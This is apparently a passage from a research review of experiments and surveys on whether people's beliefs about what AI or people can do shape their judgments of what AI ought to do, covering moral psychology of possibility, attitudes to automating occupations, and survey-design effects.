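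The experiments on blame suggest that people's answers about what AI ought to do could express blame for its makers. Suppose a company builds a system that cannot explain its decisions because a simpler system would have been less profitable. People may insist that the system ought to explain itself because someone is to blame for its inability, just as participants insisted that Adams ought to come to lunch. The difference is that Adams caused his own inability, whereas the company caused the system's.

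### Judging a robot and judging its engineers

People do judge a robot differently when they think about who programmed it. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, gave 1,002 US adults a story in which a runaway mine train is about to kill the four miners on board. Diverting it would save them but kill one miner on a side track. The researchers varied whom the question was about. Participants said whether it was permissible to divert the train, or to program the robot to do so, and whether the agent should do it:

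| Whom participants judged | Permissible | Should do it |
|---|---|---|
| A human repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A repair robot that the company's engineers had programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

People's answers about the repairman and the robot did not differ significantly on either question. But the share who said that the engineers should program the robot to divert the train was 13.4 percentage points lower than the share who said that the robot should divert it when the question did not mention engineers. Chen and Xie suggest that people may hold programmers to stricter standards because programmers decide in advance, with time to reflect.

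The third row complicates this because participants there judged the robot itself, yet their answers were close to those of participants who judged the engineers. Mentioning the engineers lowered approval by about 10 points, whether participants were asked about the robot or the engineers. Perhaps participants who read that engineers had programmed the robot were partly judging the engineers, even when they were asked only about the robot.

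The robot could divert the train in every version of the story, so the story does not test whether obligation requires ability. It does show that people's answers about what a robot should do can change while its abilities stay the same. Survey respondents who agree about what an AI can do may give different answers about what it should do if only some of them are thinking of its makers.

Researchers could test the principle on AI by changing the story about Alex's package so that a delivery robot has to bring it by 4pm but its battery fails, either from an unforeseeable fault or because its owner forgot to charge it. Participants would say separately what the robot, its owner and its manufacturer ought to do, and whether it ought to be the case that the package arrives on time. If people think of the robot as having duties, most of them should say that the dead battery cancels its duty to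 deliver, as the accident cancelled Walter's. If they mean only that the package ought to arrive, the battery should make no difference to their answer.

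## Whether disapproval changes what people think is possible

Most people seem to think that inability cancels a duty, so what they believe someone can do affects what they think that person ought to do. Influence in the other direction is harder to justify, because the fact that stealing a car is wrong is no reason to think that nobody can do it. Yet in experiments, adults who have to answer within a second and a half often say that immoral acts are impossible, and young children often say so even without a time limit. These results seem to show disapproval changing a factual judgment, as collapse requires. But the experiments asked about what people can do, not what machines can do, and most of the effect disappears when adults have time to think.

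### Judging what is possible in a second and a half

The psychologists Jonathan Phillips and Fiery Cushman published the main experiments in 2017. Participants read short stories about people with a problem to solve. In one, which Phillips (2017) gives as an example, Josh is on his way to the airport when his car breaks down near a busy intersection. Participants then judged whether it was possible for him to do various things. Across all the stories there were 144 actions of five kinds:

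- Ordinary: hail a taxi.
- Improbable: fix the car by banging on it.
- Physically impossible: teleport to the airport.
- Immoral: sneak onto public transport.
- Irrational: sell the car in exchange for a ride to the airport.

In *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible* (Phillips, 2017), half the participants had to judge within 1.5 seconds whether actions were possible, while the others could reflect first. Both groups said the ordinary actions were possible. The hurried group called immoral and irrational actions impossible almost 40% of the time, and the other group rarely did. The effect was larger for immoral actions than for irrational ones.

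Phillips gave different figures in the Harvard Gazette's *Me, steal?* (2017), saying that participants called a quarter of immoral actions impossible after reflection and as many as half when hurried. The figures for hurried participants are compatible if the 40% is an average that includes the irrational actions. "Rarely" is harder to reconcile with "a quarter", which would mean that disapproval still affects many considered answers. However, the slower group only had to wait 1.5 seconds before answering, so some of them may not have reflected much.

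Hurried people might simply guess more often. Most people who have time to think call immoral actions possible, so guessing would make those actions seem less possible and teleporting seem more possible. Both changes occurred in *Moral judgments reflect default representations of possibility*, which repeated the comparison with 192 people and 240 new actions. But guessing should also make people less likely to say that Josh can hail a taxi, and Phillips and Cushman found no real difference for ordinary actions. In *The Development of Modal Intuitions* (Goulding, Khan and colleagues, 2024), hurrying 52 adults did not change their judgments about ordinary, improbable and impossible events.

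The results for improbable events also suggest that immoral acts do not seem impossible merely because they are rare. If rarity were the reason, hurried adults should also deny that people can do improbable things. Goulding, Shtulman and colleagues (2026) conclude in their review of this research, *Denying the possible*, that they do not. But moral disapproval cannot be the whole explanation either, because selling a car for a ride to the airport is foolish but not immoral.

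### Why a bad option might seem impossible

Phillips proposes that people treat immoral and irrational acts alike because they rarely need to consider either. Josh could do more things about his car than anyone could examine, so people start with a small set of options that are likely to work and worth doing. In *How we know what not to think*, Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019) reviewed research from several fields and found the same pattern in the actions people consider by default. A hurried participant may check only whether an action belongs to this set and answer "impossible" if it does not. With more time, she can ask whether anything would stop Josh from sneaking onto a bus.

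Cushman suggests that this habit may also help people behave well, since admitting that a wrong act is possible might make it tempting. That is speculation, because the experiments measured what people said about Josh, not their own behavior.

Alternatively, hurried participants may understand the question differently. Phillips and Knobe, in *The psychological representation of modality*, point out that English speakers use "can't" for physical limits ("particles can't go faster than the speed of light") and for moral ones ("you can't keep treating her that way"). On their account, "can't" in both sentences means that none of the possibilities the speaker is considering includes the event. The speaker considers different possibilities in each case, and in many conversations people leave out those in which someone behaves badly.

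Someone who says "AI can't send people to prison" may know that software could produce a sentence and a court could enforce it. In that case, her disapproval has affected which possibilities she is talking about, but she has not underestimated the software. A survey would record the same answer from her as from someone who thinks the software would fail. Phillips and Cushman asked whether actions were "possible", a word with a less obvious moral use than "can", but they found a similar pattern with "could", "might" and "may".

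The proposed mechanism also differs from collapse because it excludes options one at a time, according to how likely and how valuable each one is, so it does not require a general feeling about Josh or about cars. Someone who likes AI could still dismiss the idea of an AI judge at first glance. Flores-Kanter (2020), in a commentary on *How We Know What Not To Think*, argues that the model should also include affect, which would bring it closer to the affect heuristic. A general dislike of AI that made people less likely to consider any use of it would produce collapse, but the experiments with Josh did not test this.

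First impressions of what is possible may influence people's judgments even after they correct those impressions. Phillips reports that people's judgments of whether someone was forced to act follow their quick sense of what was possible rather than their considered one. In *Moral judgments reflect default representations of possibility*, even unhurried moral judgments correlated more strongly with hurried judgments of possibility than with unhurried ones. So a person might agree, when asked, that AI could judge a case, but still form her view of AI judges as if they were not a real option. However, these correlations are across different actions, and an action that seems bad to people for any reason will tend to get low ratings for both morality and possibility.

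### Changing the moral rules

Watkins and Brandt (2019), in *The moral landscape of war*, repeated the main experiment as a registered report, meaning the journal reviewed their plan before they collected data. They found the effect again, and it varied with how immoral the act was, for example between killing a person and torturing a child.

But immoral acts differ from ordinary ones in other ways too. Hijacking a car, for example, is harder than hailing a taxi. To isolate the effect of disapproval, researchers need to keep the act roughly the same and change whether it is wrong. They can do this with killing in war, because the usual rules permit soldiers to kill enemy combatants but not civilians. If disapproval makes killing seem impossible, killing should seem more possible when the rules permit it. Watkins and Brandt tested whether the rules of war affect what people think is possible,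 but the war setting did not have the influence they expected.

The basic effect is therefore well supported, but it is less certain that disapproval causes it. Participants may not have accepted that killing combatants is permissible, or their first reaction to killing may be the same whatever the circumstances. If first reactions are that fixed, an argument that persuades people to accept AI sentencing might not change their quick impression of whether AI could do it.

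### How children learn to tell "could" from "should"

Young children merge the two questions without any time pressure. Shtulman and Phillips (2018), in *Differentiating "could" from "should"*, interviewed 80 children aged 3 to 10 and 101 adults about eight stories. In one, Melissa does not want to go to school because she will miss her mother. Participants heard five ways in which she might deal with this:

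- Ordinary: she and her mother agree to do something special after school.
- Impossible: she snaps her fingers and it is suddenly Saturday.
- Improbable: her mother agrees to come to all her classes.
- Unconventional: she wears her pyjamas to school.
- Immoral: she lies to her mother that the school is closed.

For half of the stories, participants said whether each event could happen in real life, and for the other half, they said whether it was okay to do. The younger children were under 6 and the older ones over 6.

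| Share of answers | Younger children | Older children | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible events could happen | 31% | 14% | 2% |
| Improbable events could happen | 53% | 79% | 83% |
| Unconventional events could happen | 56% | 91% | 97% |
| Immoral events could happen | 53% | 89% | 96% |
| Impossible events are okay to do | 48% | 52% | 64% |
| Immoral events are okay to do | 16% | 8% | 2% |

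Nearly half the time, the younger children said that immoral events, such as someone lying to a parent, could not happen, though most of them had probably done such things. They also judged about half of the impossible events to be wrong. They still separated the two questions to some extent, since they were more likely to say that immoral events could happen than that impossible ones could. When asked what could happen, they gave much the same answers about wearing pyjamas to school as about lying, which suggests that they doubted anything unexpected, whether or not it was bad.

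In only 4% of their answers did the adults, who were interviewed in person and not rushed, say that immoral events could not happen. That is far below the quarter that Phillips reported for online participants who had time to reflect, perhaps because the acts in the children's stories were so familiar.

More than a third of the time, the adults said that impossible events, such as snapping one's fingers to make it Saturday, were not okay. Shtulman and Phillips suspected that these adults were judging the motive, since Melissa is avoiding her problem in either case. In a second study, with 74 children and 78 adults, they asked instead whether each event would take magic and whether the person could get punished for it. In only 5% of their answers about impossible events, adults said the person could get punished.

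The new questions also reduced the confusion among younger children, but these children still said 25% of the time that immoral acts would take magic and 35% of the time that impossible acts deserved punishment. Shtulman and Phillips write that most younger children thought immoral acts would take magic, which fits the 25% figure only if many children said so about just one or two of the acts.

The confusion also appears outside the United States. Goulding and colleagues describe a study in which children under 6 in the United States and Nepal often denied that people can break various norms, including moral ones and rules about clothing.

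Children seem to separate what is possible from what is permissible partly by learning to question their first answer. Shtulman, Harrington and colleagues, in *Developmental Relations Between Cognitive Reflection and Modal Cognition*, gave 99 children aged 4 to 11 brainteasers such as "What do cows drink?", to which the tempting answer is milk. Children who resisted the tempting answers were better at telling the two apart, even after the researchers controlled for age, memory and self-control. Some of the links were weak, such as the correlation of 0.22 between brainteaser scores and accepting that immoral events can happen.

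Adults still connect what is possible with what is permissible to some extent. Shtulman and Phillips describe a 2013 study by Shtulman and Tong in which adults who thought more of the extraordinary events were possible, such as bringing back an extinct species, also found more of the extraordinary actions permissible, such as cleaning a toilet with an American flag. The study compared people with one another, as a test of collapse should. But the questions about possibility and permissibility concerned different things, so approval of one particular thing cannot explain the correlation. A general openness to strange ideas could explain it. In a survey about AI, that openness might make some people more willing than others to say both that AI could do something unusual and that it would be permissible.

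### From what is normal to what is right

People also draw value judgments from facts that have nothing to do with ability. *Moral judgments reflect default representations of possibility* cites research by Roberts, Gelman and Ho in which children who learned that an action was normal inferred that people ought to do it. In other studies it cites, young children intervened when someone broke the usual pattern of a simple game.

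Hurried adults do something similar. In the same paper, 584 people judged whether the 240 actions were morally permissible. In one story, Emily learns that the cake she baked for her son's class contains nuts, which one child is allergic to. Her options included finding a nut-free cake in the house (improbable), postponing the party for a month (irrational) and zapping the nuts out of the cake (impossible). Hurried participants were less likely to judge these three kinds of action permissible, even though an action such as finding a cake isn't morally wrong. Hurrying did not significantly change their judgments of immoral actions.

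Some of this may be sound reasoning. Each participant answered one of five moral questions, one of which was whether the action "should" be done. If obligation requires ability, nobody should zap nuts out of a cake, because it is impossible. But other participants were asked whether the action would be "okay" or "morally acceptable", and being unlikely or impossible does not make an action less acceptable.

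People also distinguished less between the moral questions when they were hurried. For the immoral actions, average answers to the five questions had a mean correlation of 0.83 under time pressure and 0.23 without it. With time to think, people distinguish between what should be allowed and what should be done, although the lower correlation may partly reflect how few of them think anyone should do something immoral, which leaves little variation to correlate. A quick survey about AI might therefore fail to separate people who would permit a use from people who want it.

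Adults who reason from facts to values do not always rely on what is normal. Elqayam, Wilkinson and colleagues (2017), in *Utilitarian Moral Judgment Exclusively Coheres with Inference from Is to Ought*, link the tendency to draw "ought" conclusions from factual premises to judging actions by their consequences. For example, someone who concludes that hospitals ought to use an AI system because it catches more tumours is giving a reason, as the inferential view predicts. A person who accepts the system only because every hospital has one is instead treating what is usual as right.

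If many people did the latter, acceptance of AI would rise simply because its use had spread. The German survey gives little sign of this so far, since the public expected AI to decide on hiring and promotions and disliked the idea. But those respondents were predicting what would be normal in ten years, and they may react differently to something that is already normal.

### Whether mistreatment makes a machine seem to have a mind

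Disapproval may also raise people's estimate of what a machine can do or feel. The studies in which people saw more mind in a victim because someone had harmed it suggest this. *The theory of dyadic morality* offers the explanation that people judge an act wrong because it seems harmful, and that this judgment then makes the act seem more harmful. If harm requires a victim who can suffer, someone appalled to see a man kick a robot may begin to think the robot felt it.

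Here a value judgement would influence a judgement about capacity, which is different from collapsing the two. The observer disapproves of the man's behaviour, and this leads her to attribute more capacity to the robot. Someone who disliked AI and answered every question based on that dislike would attribute less.

The experiments on Corion and Drew cannot show the size of this influence for machines, because every participant read about mistreatment. But adults attributed almost no experience to the robot that Matt pushed over, so a brief story about a playground fight evidently does not persuade them that a robot has feelings. A new experiment would measure the effect directly if half the participants read that the boss treated Corion fairly.

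### What this predicts for surveys about AI

If people judge AI as they judge other people, those who answer very quickly would tend to say that AI cannot do things they think it should not do, and those who deliberate would seldom say so. This is a prediction, because Phillips and Cushman asked what people could do, not what AI could do. The pattern may not apply to AI, since a decent person would not consider an immoral act, but a company might readily consider selling an AI judge.

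The prediction also applies to only some surveys, because a limit of 1.5 seconds is extremely short, even for a phrase as simple as "hail a taxi". The faster half of the German respondents took up to eight seconds per rating, so most of their ratings were still slow by this standard. Disapproval did not stop people from expecting criminals to misuse AI. The effect should be strongest among respondents who click through a questionnaire as fast as they can, and many researchers exclude them.

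However, reflection may do less to correct people's answers about AI than their answers about Josh. Adults already know that people sneak onto buses, but they may know nothing that would correct their first impression of whether software could recognise real remorse. Extra time did help the Australian students separate risk from benefit, but they could draw on decades of public argument about technologies such as nuclear power, and few people have comparable knowledge of AI sentencing.

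Researchers could test whether having time to think is enough to stop disapproval from affecting what people believe AI can do, or whether people also need to know more about AI. They could ask participants whether AI could do various tasks, half of which most people approve of and half of which most people don't. AI experts would have rated the two halves as equally difficult. One group would answer within two seconds, a second would take as long as they liked, and a third would first read about how current systems perform. If time is enough, the second group should rate the disapproved tasks as no less possible than the approved ones. If people also need knowledge, only the third group should rate them that way.

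## Whether objections fade when AI is described as good enough

Someone who says that AI should not do a job may mean that it would do the job badly, or that a machine should not have the job however well it performs. Friis and Riley (2025), in *Performance or Principle*, call these performance-based and principle-based objections. Only performance-based objections should fade as AI improves. To find out how common each kind is, Friis and Riley asked Americans whether AI should do various jobs, then asked again after telling them to imagine that it was better than people at those jobs.

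### One job, two descriptions of AI

The survey covered 940 occupations and had 2,357 participants, whom the researchers matched to the US census. Each participant rated ten occupations, for a total of 23,570 ratings. According to *Morally Repugnant AI?*, a seminar talk by Downes, Cranefield and Wu (2026), participants read each occupation's official title and a standard description. They then said whether people should use AI, given its current capabilities, to assist workers with the job's core tasks, and whether people should use it to automate those tasks fully. They answered both questions again while imagining that AI could "outperform humans in core tasks" and do so "at a much lower cost".

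The job and the respondent stay the same, so if an objection disappears, it probably concerned something that the new description changed. With current AI, most raters supported full automation in 30.0% of occupations. With the imagined AI, they did so in 58.3%. Support for AI as an aid was almost universal, at 94–96% according to Poznań University of Economics and Business, in *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*

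The figures of 30% and 58% are shares of occupations, not of people, so they don't measure how many people changed their minds. If support for automating a job rises from 45% to 55%, the job gains a majority even though only a tenth of the public has switched. About 25 people rated each occupation, so chance also decided many close cases. A job that 45% of Americans would automate has about a 30% chance of getting a majority among 25 raters. But the overall rise is far too large to be due to chance, since the 95% confidence intervals are 27% to 33% and 55% to 62%.

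A bigger worry is that everyone answered the two questions in the same order. Participants who had just rejected automation could see what the researchers had changed, and some may have felt that a reasonable person would change their answer. Asking separate groups the two questions would avoid this.

### Jobs that stay off limits

To identify objections of principle, Friis and Riley used a separate scale of moral repugnance, the belief that using AI in a job is wrong however well it performs. Participants rated seven statements about each occupation from 1 to 7, including "No matter how advanced AI becomes, this job should remain off-limits to machines". The researchers classed an occupation as morally repugnant to automate if the whole confidence interval around its average score lay above the midpoint of 4. About 12% of occupations met this test. The highest and lowest scores were as follows:

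| Highest | Score | Lowest | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 | File clerks | 2.17 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Search marketing strategists | 2.31 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Transportation planners | 2.38 |
| Administrative law judges and hearing officers | 5.62 | Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
| Athletes | 5.52 | Biostatisticians | 2.54 |

The 12% therefore reflects how firm people said their objections were, not how they voted on automation. About 42% of occupations failed to win a majority for automation even with better and cheaper AI, so at least 30% lacked majority support but did not count as repugnant. Objections that persist under the new description are therefore not always matters of principle. Some respondents may have had mild moral doubts about automating these jobs, while others may have doubted that AI could ever do them well or not wanted people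 to lose their livelihoods. Friis and Riley found that occupations facing public resistance tend to pay higher wages, which would fit either a wish to protect good jobs or a belief that well-paid work is hard to automate.

Even the 12% may partly depend on beliefs about what AI is. Friis and Riley told participants that the imagined AI outperformed humans, but not that it could feel. Most people in the survey by Dreksler and colleagues thought that an AI would need subjective experience to be a good therapist or a fair judge. Someone who thinks that comfort from a priest is worthless unless the priest feels compassion will not change her mind because a machine chooses better words. Her seemingly principled objection depends on a belief that the machine cannot feel, which Friis and Riley's description did not address. Researchers could test this by describing an AI therapist that feels sympathy.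 If support rose, that would show that people's objections depended on whether AI can feel.

### How the three views explain the results

We would expect the rise from 30% to 58% if people base their view of what AI ought to do on what it can do. If they oppose automating a job because they think AI would do it badly, telling them that AI would do it well removes their reason. For the jobs where better performance made no difference, people seem to keep the two questions separate and decide who should do the work without asking who would do it best. The same respondent can reason both ways, for example by letting AI replace a file clerk once it is good enough but refusing to let it replace a childminder at all.

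Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, a summary of the study, suggests that support did not rise by similar amounts across jobs when AI was described as better and cheaper. Resistance receded especially for jobs such as clerks, transportation planners and data entry keyers, and did not change for clergy, childcare workers and therapists. A general liking for AI would not explain that difference. The published shares alone do not rule out collapse, because the description may simply make people like AI more, and an equal rise in approval for every job could produce those shares. For example, if support rose by 15 points for every job, cashiers might go from 45% to 60% and gain a majority, while clergy went from 10% to 25% and did not.

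Dislike of AI also wouldn't explain why nearly everyone accepted it as an aid, since people who reject automation for that reason should also object to working beside AI. Most respondents seem to have been judging how much authority AI would have in the job, which is a judgment about the role it is entitled to rather than about the technology itself.

Friis and Riley also compared repugnance with AI's capabilities and found that acceptance does not simply follow what AI can do. People reject AI as school psychologists and fraud examiners even though it is capable of the work, and they accept it as cashiers and conveyor operators before it is able to do those jobs. This comparison is a weaker test of separation than changing the description of AI, because respondents may be wrong about what AI can do. Someone who rejects an AI fraud examiner may not know that software is good at finding fraud.

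### What a lower price changes

The imagined AI was also much cheaper, so some of the rise may come from cost. Friis and Riley count cost as part of performance, which makes sense for predicting whether people will accept automation, but price is separate from ability. A respondent might already believe that AI files documents as well as a clerk does but see no point in replacing the clerk unless the savings are large. Describing the AI as much cheaper could then change her answer without changing her view of what AI can do.

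Price may also have lowered support for some jobs. According to Poznań University of Economics and Business, customers may value some products less when they are made faster and more cheaply, and art is a likely example. Better performance alone could therefore have a smaller or larger effect than the published rise.

In *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, Chan and Kurtis (2026) registered an experiment that would separate the two. They planned to give about 1,500 US adults a choice between human and AI decisions, in court or in the use of weapons. Participants would first choose when both systems produced the same outcomes. The researchers would then improve the AI in steps, from 1% to 100%, and record when each participant switched. They would do this separately for performance, equal treatment and cost.

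This design also allows for principles that people are willing to trade for better performance. Someone who prefers a human judge when outcomes are equal, but accepts an AI judge that performs 20% better, cares about both who decides and how well. A survey with only two descriptions of AI would record her objection as performance-based. Participants who reject the AI however much it improves would count as "never-switchers", so the experiment could measure how many people have fixed objections, whereas Friis and Riley could measure only how many occupations attract them. Organisers of a public vote could use the same steps to report support at each stated level of ability.

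Researchers can also make people choose directly between ability and human authority. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) showed applicants pairs of hiring systems that varied in accuracy and in who made the decision. In one pair, an AI deciding alone wrongly rejected about 10% of qualified applicants, while a human deciding with AI suggestions wrongly rejected about 30%. An applicant who chooses the human in that pair, all else equal, accepts three times as many wrongful rejections to keep a person in charge.

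### Opponents who say that nothing would change their minds

In the moralization study, most opponents of AI said that they would still object if it proved beneficial. This result and the occupation survey's can both be true of the same people, although they seem to conflict. Suppose that 40% of the public support automating a job and 60% oppose it, and that two-thirds of the opponents will never change their minds. If better performance persuades the remaining third, support rises to 60%, a majority, even though most of the original opponents still object.

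The studies also asked about different uses of AI. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* covered a few, including art and romantic companionship, which are more like therapy than filing. Friis and Riley covered the whole labour market, including jobs such as conveyor operator, where probably few people have moral feelings about using AI. They also counted each occupation equally, however many people work in it.

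People may also be poor judges of how firm their own views are. The moralization study asked opponents whether their opinion would change, whereas Friis and Riley changed the description and asked for the opinion again. Researchers have had a similar argument about genetically engineered food. *Moral opposition to genetically engineered food* surveyed 1,599 people and found that most opponents said they wanted it prohibited whatever its risks and benefits. The share ranged from 81.3% of opponents in the United States to 93.1% in France. *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food “Morally Absolutist”?* argues in response that people oppose such food because they think it is unsafe and of doubtful value. If so, an opponent who ticks "regardless of the benefits" may never have believed there were any.

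The food opponents who gave this answer did differ from other opponents in ways that suggest they were sincere, such as being less willing to eat the food. Changing the description also has a weakness, because respondents give up nothing by accepting an AI that does not exist. The survey of occupations may therefore make objections look less firm than they are, while asking people to predict their own views may make them look firmer.

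### Reasons people give in their own words

For *Why (Not) Use AI?*, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) recruited 197 participants on Prolific and asked each about five uses of AI, either in jobs, such as lawyer or primary school teacher, or in personal health, such as medical advice. Participants said whether each use should be developed, gave their own reasons, and then completed a sentence about what would change their minds. A language model sorted the answers, and the researchers checked its sorting against 100 answers that people had sorted.

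Most participants reasoned about costs and benefits. They did so in 91.0% of answers about AI for IT support, and the average rating for that use implies that 83 of 100 participants wanted it developed. Appeals to rules, such as the claim that it is immoral for AI to try to sell things, were most common for the AI teacher and the AI lawyer, but even there they appeared in only 30.0% and 22.0% of answers. These two uses were also the least popular and the ones people disagreed about most, with about 38 and 52 of 100 participants in favour.

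Sorting reasons this way does not fully separate ability from principle. Mun and colleagues counted "because it would not have human sympathy" as an appeal to a rule, although it is a claim about what AI lacks. Their cost-benefit reasons included wider access to medical advice, which depends on more than how good the advice is.

The conditions for switching are closer to the question of whether permission follows ability:

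| What would change the participant's mind | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Functionality (performance, bias, privacy) | 53% |
| Usage (such as human supervision) | 40% |
| Societal impact (such as job losses) | 36% |
| Nothing, or no applicable condition | 7% |

An answer could mention several conditions. The shares are approximate, since they do not match the paper's separate figures for jobs and health. For jobs, societal impact came up slightly more often than functionality (45% versus 43%). Many people would therefore judge an AI worker by its effect on other people.

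For every use except the AI teacher, most people who mentioned functionality were supporters who said they would turn against an AI that worked badly. This suggests that many people think an AI must work well to be allowed, but that working well is not enough. For the AI teacher, the condition that most often won over opponents was a benefit to society. Better performance may therefore persuade fewer opponents than the jump from 30% to 58% suggests.

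The 7% looks very low beside the moralization study, but it includes supporters as well as opponents. Participants also had to finish a sentence such as "Lawyer AI should be developed if…", which prompts people to state a condition even if they don't have one. A person who would never accept an AI lawyer might write "if it were as good as a human" just to complete the survey.

When professionals discuss their own work, they talk about both what AI can do and what it should be used for. Downes and colleagues asked academics and communications staff which tasks they gave to generative AI, and sorted the answers into these two categories. One marketer would let it make infographics but not pictures of products for sale, because customers need to trust those, not because the software draws them badly. People also accepted AI for some tasks within a job but not others, which a question about automating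 all of a job's core tasks would miss.

### When AI improved in reality

Between early 2022 and the summer of 2023, people saw AI improve and did not have to imagine it. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) surveyed about 1,500 Swiss adults at each of these times, before and after ChatGPT launched. Acceptance fell significantly for four of the seven kinds of decision in the survey. The share who found AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%, and support for leaving decisions entirely to humans rose from 18% to 26%.

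This does not refute the idea that people become more willing to let AI decide as it becomes more capable, because they learned much else about AI in those months besides its improvement. AI's share of Swiss news coverage tripled, with intense discussion of both its dangers and its benefits, and anyone who tried ChatGPT could see it make mistakes. Some people may have inferred new risks from its new abilities. Others may have come to dislike AI in general and so accepted it less for every decision, as we would expect from collapse, although acceptance did not fall significantly in three of the seven cases. Researchers could also ask how well AI would make each decision, then check whether people who came to think it more capable were the ones who became less willing to let it decide.

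## How question wording and survey format can create or hide the difference

Most of the survey evidence depends on how people understood the questions and used the answer scales. Respondents who distinguish what AI can do from what it should do may seem to merge the two if a question uses one phrase for both, or if they give the same answer to every question on a page. People who don't normally make the distinction may appear to do so because the researcher told them to. Survey researchers have studied these effects in experiments, though mostly with questions about welfare, politics or health.

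### What "should" and "can" leave open

"Should" can express a prediction or a prescription, and "can" may refer to ability or permission. If a survey asks whether AI can be a doctor, one person may consider whether it could diagnose patients, and another whether the law lets software hold a medical licence. If both say no, only the first has given an opinion about AI's abilities.

"Should be able to" combines both problems. English speakers also use "be able to" for rights, as in "tenants should be able to keep pets", which has nothing to do with how good tenants are with animals. So agreement with "AI should be able to refuse a request" could mean at least four things:

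| What the respondent may mean | A question that asks only about this |
|---|---|
| AI can probably do this by now | How often do today's AI systems refuse requests? |
| The ability would be a good thing | Would it be good or bad if AI systems could refuse requests? |
| Companies may build such AI | Should the law let companies sell AI systems that refuse requests? |
| AI has a right to refuse | If an AI system refuses a request, do people have a duty to accept that? |

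This ambiguity matters for the study by Mays and Novozhilova, who surveyed 601 people about the capabilities AI "should be able to have", then used a statistical method called two-step clustering to group people who gave similar answers. They found three groups:

- AI humanizers expect empathy and social interaction from AI.
- AI pragmatists expect cognitive capabilities.
- AI skeptics prefer AI with limited human-like traits and emphasise task-oriented roles.

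A person's group and how threatening they found AI predicted their enthusiasm for giving AI various roles in their lives. This could be evidence that beliefs about what AI can become affect what people want it to do. But if participants read "should be able to" as a question about what they would like, the study shows only a link between two preferences. The word "expect" doesn't resolve the ambiguity, since a teacher can expect good behaviour from a class without predicting it.

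A single attitude to AI could produce all three groups, including the pragmatists, who favour thinking over empathy, if most people find it easier to accept AI that thinks than AI that empathises. Enthusiasts would then accept both, lukewarm people only the thinking, and opponents neither. A large group that wanted empathy from AI but not analytical ability would be harder to explain this way.

Other researchers have used less ambiguous wording. In March 2024 the UK's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, surveyed 1,583 adults about chatbots. It asked whether chatbots should "always be obliged" to reveal that they are not human, which is hard to mistake for a request for a forecast. It also asked whether developers should train chatbots to avoid expressing emotions. That wording makes clear that developers would have to act, but someone who says yes may want chatbots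 to stop faking feelings or to hide real ones.

Small changes of verb can also affect answers. Mun and colleagues describe their main question as whether a technology "should exist", but their questionnaire asked whether it "should be developed". Someone who would be glad to have an AI lawyer might still say it shouldn't be developed because she thinks the money should go to legal aid.

A question can also steer people toward one kind of moral reasoning. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024), a critique of surveys in AI research, discusses a pilot survey that asked people which consequences of AI they wanted and which they considered risky. The researchers note that they could have asked "What rules should a beneficial AI technology follow?" or "How would you describe a generous AI?" People have to predict what AI will do to answer a question about consequences, but not to answer the one about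 rules, so asking about consequences probably encourages them to base their approval on what they think AI can do.

Answers to questions about what AI can do can also reflect approval of it. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), participants rated from 1 to 10 how much they agreed that their AI agent "has a sense for what is right and wrong". Agreeing credits the agent with an ability but also compliments it, so someone who distrusts AI may disagree to avoid giving the compliment. Another item in the study, that AI agents are capable of thinking analytically, sounds less like moral praise, so it is a safer measure of what people think AI can do.

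### How one question affects the next

People answer survey questions partly from whatever is already on their minds, including the previous question. In 2019 researchers in Hungary asked members of an online panel whether social benefits prevent widespread poverty. *A comparison of question order effects on item-by-item and grid formats* reports that participants who had just been asked whether benefits make people lazy rated them as less effective against poverty when each question appeared on its own page. When the questions appeared together in a grid, the order made no significant difference.

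Suppose researchers ask people whether AI is biased and then whether it should sentence criminals. The first question brings bias to mind, so more people may base their view of AI sentencing on it. Their answers would suggest that they infer what AI should do from what it is like, but the question order would have helped create that link. If the sentencing question comes first, people who reject AI sentencing may then look for faults in AI to justify their answer. They would seem not to separate what AI is like from what it should do.

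An earlier question can also increase the difference between answers. *A comparison of question order effects on item-by-item and grid formats* describes a study in which Germans rated the European Union less favourably if they had just rated Germany. People also sometimes don't repeat in an answer what they have already told the researcher. A respondent who has just said that AI sentencing would be unfair may therefore ignore fairness when asked for her overall view of it, and so appear to separate the two questions.

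Question order can change the correlations between answers as well as the averages. The correlation between people's ratings of their health and their life satisfaction can be about twice as high when the health question comes first. A team that repeated two classic question-order experiments in the United States and 11 other countries found only weak evidence that the effects generalise, so researchers cannot subtract a standard order effect from their results. Each survey about AI would need to randomise the order and check whether it affected the results.

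### Answers in a straight line

Online surveys often present related questions as a grid, with a statement in each row and the same answer options across the top. This saves time, but people tend to assume that things close together on a screen are related. *The Effects of Grouping Response Options* cites experiments by Tourangeau and colleagues in which answers to related questions correlated more strongly when the questions shared a grid.

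Some people also choose the same option in every row, which survey researchers call straightlining. Suppose a fifth of respondents do this, and the options they choose vary as much as other people's answers do. Even if capacity and entitlement answers are unrelated among everyone else, the correlation in the whole sample will be 0.20. If all the straightliners choose the middle option, and other people's answers also average near the middle, straightlining will hardly change the correlation.

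Giving each question its own page should reduce straightlining (choosing the same answer for every question), but in the Hungarian study this was the format in which question order affected answers. The Hungarian researchers also found little evidence that people took more shortcuts in grids, and earlier findings differ on how much worse grids are. Neither format is clearly better for comparing judgments about AI, so it would be sensible to use both and see whether the correlation between those judgments changes.

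### The habit of agreeing

Agreement bias, or acquiescence, is a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. Hill and Roberts (2023) randomly gave people opposite versions of the same yes-or-no questions and found that this bias can raise the apparent number of believers in some conspiracy theories by more than 50%. Hill and Roberts (2025) corrected an error in that paper caused by miscoded education data for 14 respondents.

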